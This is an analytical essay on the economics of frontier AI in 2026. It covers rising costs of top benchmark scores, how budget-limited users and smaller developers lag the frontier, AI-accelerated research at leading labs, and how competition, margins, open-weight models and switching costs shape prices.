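The cost of the top score rose and fell in 2026. In June, running the full index cost $9,940 for Fable 5 and $4,970 for the previous leader, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. Opus 5 then scored slightly higher than Fable 5 for 25% less, and Fable 5.1 raised the cost of the top score by 60%. Days later, GPT-6 Astra tied with Fable 5.1 on a harder version of the index, costing $3.26 a task compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Multiplying these changes together puts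 the cost of the top score in early September about where it was before Fable 5.

That is a rough calculation across several versions of one index, and three months can't overturn a longer trend. GPT-6 Astra also cost OpenAI's customers about 60% more per task than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the figures are a reason to prefer the low end of the range of 3 to 18 when looking ahead.

The newest flagships, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, cost a fifth less per token than the models they replaced. A task still costs the same if the new model uses 25% more tokens, and Fable 5.1 used 70% more output tokens than Fable 5. OpenAI says its GPT-6.2 models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which would make each task cheaper. Willison's pelican test, run at maximum effort, is weak evidence against this, since it cost 40% more with the new Astra than with the old one.

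The price of matching an older frontier model has clearly fallen. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. On 29 September, GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point less than GPT-6 Astra and cost $0.72 a task instead of $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). By mid-November, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score at about 15% of its cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

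### How far behind a fixed budget falls

A short calculation shows how the two trends together affect a user who can't afford the best model. Suppose the frontier model costs P per standard task today and this price rises g-fold a year, while the price of any existing level of capability falls d-fold a year. The user can spend b per task.

After t years, the best model the user can afford matches the frontier of L years earlier, where L is the lag. When that level was new, it cost P × g^(t − L). Since then it has become d^L times cheaper, and its price has just come down to the user's budget:

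P × g^(t − L) / d^L = b

Taking logarithms and solving for L gives

L = [ln(P/b) + t ln g] / (ln g + ln d)

Suppose a frontier model costs $10 a task and a user's budget is $1, so P/b is 10. If the frontier price triples each year and existing capability becomes ten times cheaper each year, the best model the user can afford today is ln(10)/ln(30) = 2.30/3.40, or about 0.7 years, behind the frontier. On the same budget, that lag grows to 1.0 years after one year, 1.3 after two and 1.6 after three.

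Each year this user falls about four months further behind the frontier, so the model they can get still improves by about eight months' worth of frontier progress. That is good news for someone with a fixed task, but someone competing with users of the best model faces a widening gap.

If the budget also triples every year, P/b stays at 10, the term containing t drops out, and the lag remains 0.7 years. The $1 budget then has to reach $27 after three years. A company whose AI earns more as it improves might manage that, but a school or a household probably won't. If the budget and the frontier price both stay fixed, the lag stays at one year. At the pessimistic end of Gundlach and colleagues' ranges, the frontier price rises 18-fold a year and the price of older capability falls 5-fold, so the lag for a fixed budget grows from half a year to 2.4 years over three years. A negative result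 means that the user can afford the frontier.

The constant rates are a simplification. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest for new capabilities, which helps users who are only slightly behind. Replacing the tenfold fall with their slowing one, and keeping the other numbers, gives a lag of about 0.45 years today and 1.2 after three years. Real prices also drop in steps, when a company releases a cheaper model or changes its price list. The formula assumes that every model is on sale in any quantity, so it doesn't apply to a model that its developer withholds or rations. It also measures the lag in time rather than capability, although a year's lag leaves a user further behind when models are improving quickly.

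### Ord and Denain on whether the burden lasts

Toby Ord expects the cost of long answers to last because it recurs with every use. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), he tried to estimate what this means for agents. The evaluator METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Ord divided the agent's cost for a task of that length by the hours a human would need, which gives something like an hourly wage.

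At their most economical, the models on METR's chart cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limit of what each model could do, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. Models with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concludes that headline results might become "the Formula 1 of AI performance", meaning possible but not practical.

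The evidence for this is thin, as Ord partly acknowledges. The chart covers few models, and METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of o1, an expensive older model. The method probably also overstates costs, because the chart shows a ceiling on spending per task, which the longest tasks may reach while typical ones finish for much less.

In Epoch AI's reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain points out that every model in Ord's comparison was state of the art at its release, so the comparison can't show how cheap the same work becomes later. Denain imagines that the first AI able to replicate the web interface of a complex economic model does the job for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold each year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

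Ord and Denain disagree less than it seems, since Ord also expects costs to come down after "some additional period of time". Denain's argument is the better guide for someone who needs that one interface and can wait for it to get cheaper. But a company that has to match its rivals' tools every year can't wait. It will face a new $50,000 job by the time the old one costs $500, so Ord is right that the burden persists for that company.

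### What benchmark prices leave out

A reader called Mira objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that a benchmark price covers only the model's own work. Finished work also requires retries, supporting software and often a person to check the result, so Mira expects the full price to fall much more slowly.

If an attempt costs $1, a person spends $20 worth of time checking it, and half the attempts succeed, a finished task costs $42 on average. Making the model ten times cheaper lowers that only to $40.20. If its success rate also rises from 50% to 90%, the cost drops to about $22. Where people do the checking, a more reliable model can therefore be worth far more than a cheaper one, and the frontier model may be the economical choice despite its price. This advantage shrinks where software can check the answer, as with code that comes with good tests, because checking then costs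 little and the total cost falls almost in proportion to the model's price.

Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the fall comes from investor subsidies, since AI companies have sold their services at a loss. Subsidies could distort the figures for a single year, but they are a less convincing explanation of a five-year trend. Even if sellers had charged their full costs at the start and only a tenth of them at the end, subsidies would account for about a 1.6-fold fall each year, and prices would still have fallen about 8-fold a year for other reasons. Subsidies matter more for continuity, because a customer who builds a business on a price below cost may lose that price when the seller needs a profit.

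### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

A user's bill is the price per token, times the tokens per task, times the number of tasks. Tokens per task and the number of tasks can grow faster than the price per token falls. Anthropic cut Fable 5.1's price for rereading stored text by 75%, which saved about $1.40 on each index task, but the task still cost more than before because the model wrote so much.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern in benchmarking. The price of a given score fell steeply, but the cost of testing a model stayed flat or rose because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models now costs thousands of dollars, a serious expense for a small university group. Running Artificial Analysis' index on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $1,498 in late 2025, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, compared with $9,940 for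 Fable 5 the following June. The index changed in between, so part of that increase comes from harder questions.

Ordinary users also spend more partly because they ask harder questions. The same model, Fable 5.1, cost $3.76 a task on the index of early September, $7.63 on the next version and $10.85 on a later one as the tests changed, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. Similarly, when a better model arrives, people give it longer documents and bigger projects. If a tenfold fall in the price of a token leads them to use twenty times as many tokens, total spending doubles. Demand on the provider's chips also doubles if each chip produces ten times as many tokens, but it rises twentyfold if the chips produce no more than before.

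## Do efficiency gains help followers catch up or leaders pull ahead?

Efficiency gains also affect who can build strong models, and therefore how many suppliers users can choose from. Cheaper training helps small developers reach today's frontier, but it also lets the largest developers advance the frontier without spending more.

### One gain, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. A developer's money, i, buys an amount of computation that depends on the price and speed of chips, f_h(i). Algorithms then turn that computation into a model with performance p:

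p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, with two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance, which benefits the biggest spender too.

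Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and a follower spends $10 million. Both can use every new method, and efficiency improves tenfold a year. After two years, the follower's $10 million buys what $1 billion buys today, but the leader's $1 billion buys what would cost $100 billion today. The follower stays two years behind and always has a hundredth of the leader's computation.

If the leader's budget is R times the follower's and efficiency improves g-fold a year, the follower lags by ln R / ln g years. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be 2 years behind if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and 4.2 years behind if it improved threefold. Faster progress shortens the lag, but the leader can still use R times as much computation.

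In practice, leaders also spend more each year. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. If the leader in the example triples its budget every year and the follower's budget stays the same, the hundredfold gap grows to 2,700-fold in three years.

Followers do catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending more on that task now barely improves accuracy. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leader may still keep its customers, for example by building its model into software they already use.

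### The Meek Models argument

How much better the leader's model is depends on the shape of f_a, which Pilz and colleagues leave open. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, supply a shape and conclude that "meek" models, built on small budgets, will approach the best ones. They use a scaling law, an equation that researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

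L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of operations used in training, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. The 1.7 represents the part of human text that nobody could predict. Ten times more computation removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7, so each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

In their model, two developers start with $1,000 each, enough for 10^20 operations and roughly the state of the art in 2017. Every year, chips give both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make it go 2.8 times as far. Together these multiply effective computation by 3.92. The follower keeps its budget at $1,000, while the leader multiplies its own by 3.57 a year, so the leader's effective computation grows 14-fold. The gap between them after t years is:

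Gap = 1070 × [(3.92^t × 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10^20)^(−0.155)]

| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing. The last row is impossible, since the leader would be spending about as much as the whole world produces in a year. But a leader that can't keep raising its budget loses its advantage even sooner. If its spending levels off after five years, the gap after ten is 0.06 instead of 0.09. The timing is less certain, because with an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

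Gundlach and colleagues also consider someone who wants to run a model, not train one, on a fixed budget per token. This user catches up sooner because a tenfold fall in running costs lets them run a model ten times larger, and training a model of that size well takes about a hundred times the computation.

Their data support the claim about users better than the one about developers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best models overall. When they compared models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for a fixed training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

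### What a small gap in loss can hide

A gap of 0.09 means that the leader's model gives the correct next token about 9% more probability on average. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer, who can see both models' probabilities, would need to tell with 95% confidence which model is better. The observer needs about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap, which is 13 tokens near the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. They take this increase as a sign that the models become hard to tell apart. But 220 tokens is less than a page, and an AI agent may write millions of tokens.

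A small gap in average loss can also hide a large difference in ability. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. The weaker model gives the right answer a probability of 10%, and the stronger one gives it 99%. If they do equally well on everything else, their average loss differs by only 0.0023, although only one of them can do arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues also use arithmetic as an example, and accept that tiny differences in loss may correspond to large differences in capability.

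Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step task without error about 90% of the time, compared with about 35% for a model that gets each step right 90% of the time. When Gundlach and colleagues required several correct test answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasted longer.

Under their assumptions, the follower also falls further behind in time. After five years its model matches the one the leader had 2.4 years earlier, and after ten years it matches the one the leader had 4.8 years earlier. The loss gap narrows only because each year of progress reduces the leader's loss by less than the year before. A slightly worse model is good enough for routine work, but not for contests where even a slim advantage decides the winner. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading and lawsuits as examples, and Gundlach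 and colleagues concede that the leader might keep pulling away in adversarial settings.

They are also unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning. The scaling law describes a model learning to predict a fixed body of human text, which limits what there is to learn, but reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what people have written. They argue that returns to longer reasoning would still diminish if extra computation during use only substitutes for training computation, but they allow that it might do something different.

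Results at the frontier don't yet show a slowdown from diminishing returns. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Returns could still be diminishing, because developers were also spending more and the index doesn't measure loss. But the speed-up makes it risky to assume that the leaders will soon run out of room to improve.

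### Scale or secret methods?

A follower needs money to catch up if leaders are ahead because they have more chips, but money alone won't be enough if the lead comes from what they know. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in a study of 809 models, which also measured shared efficiency gains.

They compared the best model at the start of their period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score on MMLU-Pro rose from 30% to 85%, a gain of 2.5 on the logit scale, while training computation grew about 5,000-fold. The increase in computation alone would have added 2.9, methods shared across the field 0.7, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3. The rest, about −1.3, reflects how efficient each model was by its own developer's standards, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's. Overall, they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to computation.

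Private methods mattered more for small models. Microsoft used computation 60 times as effectively as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as effectively. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computation 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th, so a company's methods don't guarantee an efficient model.

The study's evidence is weaker for the most secretive companies. Its estimates imply that OpenAI was about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the standard error is almost as large as the effect, so OpenAI may have had no such advantage. The training computation figures for the large closed models are outside estimates, although leaving those models out didn't change the main finding. For the non-reasoning models the study covers, money for chips looks like the bigger obstacle for followers trying to reach the frontier.

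Followers may also be able to invent their own methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computation used in the papers that introduced them. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which would cost $400 at the price Gundlach and colleagues assume. About half of the 36 innovations needed no more computation than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips.

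These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and closed developers' unpublished work. The computation used for innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

A follower may find it harder to test new methods than to invent them. Ho's guide for Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer with few chips can't find out which ones will fail at large scale. Some methods, such as the transformer, also save proportionally more computation in larger training runs. If both developers adopt a method that makes the follower's $10 million go five times as far and the leader's $1 billion go twenty times as far, the gap in effective computation grows from 100-fold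 to 400-fold.

### When the leaders' models do the research

In a 2023 footnote, Pilz and colleagues suggested that leaders might use their models as automated researchers and so become more efficient than their rivals. The leading developers now use their models this way on a large scale.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it polled 130 research staff who were already using the model. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

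By August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Leading means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. The exact percentage calls for some caution because Claude rated its own share of the work in the roughly 15,000 tasks Anthropic sampled.

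OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day at list prices, and the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were completing 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference software.

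A follower can use released models in the same way, but it pays more. At $600 a day per researcher, the cost is $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays only to run its own chips, and its researchers don't have to wait for a model's release.

More output doesn't mean equally faster progress. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, faster coding can raise output only so far. Someone who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output. An eightfold rise suggests engineers are now writing code they once wouldn't have thought worth the time, and that code probably adds less value per line.

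Experiments also need chips, however quickly agents write the code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that Anthropic's staff would have to work about five times faster for overall progress to double. Anthropic's estimate, as Redwood interprets it, is closer to forty times. OpenAI expects computation to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits, which would again favour whoever has the most chips.

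To measure the effect on progress directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and looked at the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

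Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, the information it withheld would help its followers.

### If the gains stay private

In the earlier example, the leader had a hundred times the follower's budget and both gained tenfold in efficiency each year. Now suppose the leader's private models double the pace of its research, so that it makes two years' progress in one and gains 100-fold a year, while the follower still gains tenfold. The follower still reaches today's frontier in two years, but its lag then grows from two years to three by year four and to four by year six. If the leader's research is only 1.4 times as fast, the lag is about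 2.6 years at year four and 3.1 at year six.

The lag stops growing if the leader's methods reach the follower after a fixed delay of D years:

Lag = D + ln R / ln g

With a delay of one year and a 100-fold yearly gain, the lag is 1 + 1 = 2 years, the same as before the research sped up. With a six-month delay, it falls to 1.5 years. In this example, AI-assisted research at the leading companies helps a follower catch up only if the leaders' methods spread in less than a year.

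Methods spread when developers publish them, when staff change jobs and when rivals discover them independently. The leading companies now publish their methods less reliably. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Barnett could trace the methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because Meta and DeepSeek described how they trained those models.

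Even when methods spread, a follower with a smaller budget closes the gap in quality only if extra computation brings diminishing returns in the work users want done. Diminishing returns are likely in routine office work, where quality has a natural ceiling, and much less likely in computer security. The third condition is that the leaders' private models don't become the main source of faster research. Agents still need a lot of human direction, but the share of Anthropic's work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so this condition may not last.

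If these conditions don't hold, followers fall further behind the frontier, but their access to any fixed level of capability still improves. In the example with a doubled research pace, the follower's efficiency rises tenfold every year, and it can build today's best model two years from now.

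## When does competition pass savings on to users?

A provider that halves the cost of serving a model can cut its price or keep the savings. The main reason to cut the price is competition, which is stronger when rivals offer similar models and have spare chips to run them.

### Two sellers

Suppose companies A and B offer equally good models, each spends $2 on computing per task, and either could serve the whole market. If both charge $6, A can win every customer by charging $5.99. B then has a reason to charge even less, and the two keep undercutting each other until the price reaches $2. If a new method then halves both companies' costs, the same process lowers the price to $1, so users get the entire saving.

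Now suppose A's model is better, so that buyers value each task $5 more when A does it. B can't charge less than $2 without losing money, so A can charge just under $7 and keep every customer. If both companies' costs fall to $1, A has to cut its price to just under $6. But if only A's costs fall, B still can't go below $2, so A can leave its price unchanged and keep the whole saving.

A shortage of chips has a different effect. Suppose the models are equally good again, but each company can complete only 200 tasks a day. At $2 buyers would want 900 tasks, but the companies can supply only 400, so the price rises to $12, where buyers want 400. Neither company gains by undercutting the other, because it couldn't serve the extra customers. Cheaper electricity would lower both companies' costs but leave the price at $12. A method that gets 25% more tasks out of the same chips would lower the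 price to $10, because the companies would then have 500 tasks to sell.

Savings therefore reach users when several suppliers have spare capacity and models near the frontier, and when customers can switch easily, which the example assumes.

The example also leaves out the cost of training, which a price equal to the running cost does nothing to recover. Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that developers recover much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before "competition emerges, and margins compress". This fits Roodman and Bye's suggestion that a new capability earns a premium only briefly.

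### How concentrated the market is

In an article for the World Economic Forum, Kostanyan warns that three providers account for roughly 88% of API use among US enterprises, giving them substantial power over prices. The figure comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In November 2025, Menlo asked 495 decision-makers at American companies how much of their AI work ran on each model. It weighted the answers by the size of each company's operations and checked them against published accounts. Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%.

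Another venture capital firm, a16z, surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies and found OpenAI first, with 56% of spending. The officers expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Those 2026 shares add up to 89%, which is close to the total in the other survey, although the two surveys have different companies in first place.

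A high total doesn't prove power over prices, since two sellers were enough to bring the price down to cost in the first example. The leaders have also changed places quickly. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Kostanyan's warning is more convincing when chips are scarce, because three suppliers with full data centres can all charge high prices without agreeing to.

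### Margins and capacity

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and serving tokens to customers cost it $2.4 billion, according to Kahn's (2026) report on its October prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Customers therefore paid almost seven times the direct cost of what they used, which is a margin of 85% (Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*).

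Much of that margin pays for research and training. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its total spending on computing in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15%.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that, according to the filing, contract discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the average reduction was a little over 3%. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls by 47% a quarter. The two figures measure different things, because a customer who moves to a better model at the same price gains without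 paying less. But they suggest that Anthropic's customers took most of their gains as better models rather than lower prices.

Nobody outside the company can check this for individual models. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the filing omits the number of tokens sold and the revenue and cost per token. They want American regulators to require these figures, much as oil producers must report their output, average price and production cost.

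OpenAI, by contrast, took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to press reports that Cape Fear Advisors summarise in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The spending includes research, so these totals don't show whether OpenAI sold tokens for less than they cost to serve. But its customers paid well under half of the company's costs, and others had to finance the rest.

Anthropic usually orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its near-term costs are fixed. Strauss and O'Reilly compare the company to an airline that has leased its planes. The airline gains from selling an empty seat at any fare above the small cost of carrying one more passenger, but has no reason to discount once its planes are full. Anthropic had no spare capacity in the third quarter, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, which it says costs significantly more than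 capacity under long contracts.

That could reverse. Shawn Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in seven supply deals, about 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. But many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. If demand fell short of its plans, Anthropic would be paying for idle chips and would have a strong reason to lower prices. The new capacity might also come late. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, Anthropic warns that some of its partners rely on outside finance to build data centres, and that tighter credit could delay the work or raise its cost.

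### The price cuts of autumn 2026

On 21 September, xAI released Grok 4.7 and promoted it as good value for its performance. A day later, new models from OpenAI and Anthropic removed much of Grok's price advantage, Mills (2026) reports in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna halved the cost to its top business customers compared with the previous versions. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Each company probably set its price expecting the others to cut theirs, since a day is too short to prepare a new model in response to Grok.

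Companies kept releasing cheaper models. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash became the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, after its usage rose 172% in a week. Anthropic released a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in October. By 9 November Meta had added Muse Ember, which costs about a fiftieth as much per task as Meta's Muse Wonder. Muse Ember scored 36 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 44 for Muse Wonder.

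Mills cites a report by the trading firm Citadel Securities that found cheaper tokens were increasing usage and total spending on AI was still rising. The extra usage is encouraging for access, but it also fills the spare capacity that made price cuts worthwhile. Price competition can therefore weaken until new data centres open.

DeepSeek had raised its prices in August, and the September cuts mostly excluded the top models. Sacra listed Anthropic's prices per million output tokens as $10 for Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Prices for the highest tier fell only in November, when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both went on sale at $40.

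Two models with nearly equal scores and identical prices look like close substitutes, so competition should push their price towards the running cost. Anthropic's average margin suggests that the price is still far above that cost. The reason could be a shortage of chips, customers who stay with one model because they find it better for their own work, or a belief at each company that the other would match any price cut. The published figures aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

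### Village's estimate for open-weight models

An open-weight model was the best buy at only 3% of budgets on 31 October 2026, down from 41% in June, according to Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026). This happened even though many companies can host open-weight models, which ought to make them hard to beat on price.

Village, a company that sells data tools, scores each model's capability from public benchmarks and estimates its cost per task from evaluators' test runs. It then finds the most capable model available within each of 201 budgets, which run from 1% to 300% of what GPT-5 costs per task at high effort. The budgets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 1% to 2% counts as much as the range from 100% to 200%. In June, the budgets for which an open-weight model was the most capable option together covered roughly a tenfold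 range of prices. By the end of October, they covered a range of less than 20%.

The share depends on the range of budgets considered. When Village widened the range to run from 0.3% to 1,000% of GPT-5's cost, the October share rose to 16%, because tiny open-weight models still win at the lowest budgets. This implies that they win at nearly all budgets between 0.3% and 1%. The overall pattern stayed the same when Village narrowed the range to between 3% and 100%, or dropped models with few benchmark results.

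The share also swings with each release. It was 7% in June 2025, 52% in September and 30% in December. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, along with Claude Haiku 5.5, took most of the budgets that open-weight models had held in June 2026. One strong, cheap release from DeepSeek could win many of them back.

Village offers three possible reasons for the closed companies' success:

- They can distil their own frontier models into cheap ones, while their terms generally forbid competitors to train on the outputs.
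- They release whole families of models at different prices. OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 families held 11 of the 21 places on Village's price-performance frontier.
- They may serve each task more cheaply because they operate on a much larger scale.

Cheap models quickly followed the flagships, which supports the first reason. Haiku 5.5, for example, came out two weeks after Opus 5.5. The third reason is harder to test without figures for cost per token. Village doesn't consider the further possibility that some closed companies sell their cheap models at a loss to win customers.

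Artificial Analysis' results for individual models support the same conclusion. The autumn models that scored within a point of GPT-6 Astra at a fraction of its cost were GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, both also from OpenAI. Muse Ember was the cheapest model tested at its score.

Village's measure counts only the winner at each budget, so it leaves out an open-weight model that is slightly weaker than a closed one at the same price. Such a model can still hold prices down. In the two-seller example, B sells nothing when A's model is better, but A can't charge more than $7 because B is there. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, but Mills credits open-weight rivals with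 making the top American companies more attentive to cost.

Some companies have a reason to keep offering cheap open models even if the models earn nothing. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that Nvidia can price its models low because it mainly wants to sell chips.

### Different prices for different customers

Even a company without close rivals can profit from users who can't pay much, provided it can charge them less than everyone else. Economists call this price discrimination. Suppose a single seller has 100 business customers who would each pay up to $50 a month and 300 students who would pay up to $5, and that each user costs $2 to serve. If it must charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $50, earning $4,800 a month, but the students lose access. With a separate $5 price for students, its profit rises to $5,700 and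 everyone has access.

The seller needs a way to keep businesses off the student plan. It also needs spare capacity, because a seller that could serve only 100 people would choose the businesses.

Providers can set prices by who the customer is, as with student discounts and lower prices in poorer countries, or let customers choose between offers. Anthropic, for example, charges less for batch processing, so a researcher who can wait for an answer pays less than a company that needs one immediately. The provider can run batch jobs when its chips would otherwise be idle. Free plans attract people who would never subscribe, and OpenAI has tested advertising on its free and Go plans, which lets advertisers pay part of the cost.

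Batch discounts can widen access to frontier models, because customers pay less for the same model if they accept slower responses. Free plans mostly give people a smaller model, so they widen access to a fixed level of capability. A company that wants free users to upgrade has a reason to keep its free plan worse than it needs to be, unless a rival offers a better one.

### What keeps customers from leaving

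The fixed cost of switching models weakens competition most for customers who run few tasks. Suppose a company would have to spend $50,000 to rewrite and test its software for a different model. If it runs 100,000 tasks a year, its current supplier can charge up to 50 cents more per task than an equally good rival before the company could recover the cost of switching within a year. If it runs only 10,000 tasks, the supplier can charge up to $5 more per task.

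In a16z's survey of large companies, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 81% of respondents were testing or using at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Some customers do switch providers. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to Sacra. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers' dislike of several Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

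Price is only one reason organisations switch models. In a 2024 Menlo survey that Willison (2024) quotes, 44% named it as a motive, about as many as named security or performance. Tully and colleagues report that people who use AI for coding will pay more for a better model. Where that is true, easy switching pushes companies to improve their best models more than to discount them.

Long contracts make switching harder. Anthropic offers large customers cheaper tokens if they commit to a minimum amount of spending for several years, with no right to cancel. In return for the discount, customers give up the threat to leave. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist long contracts and consider using several models. The lock-in is modest so far. Anthropic's contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion at the end of September, up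 from $10.8 billion three months earlier but still less than its third-quarter revenue.

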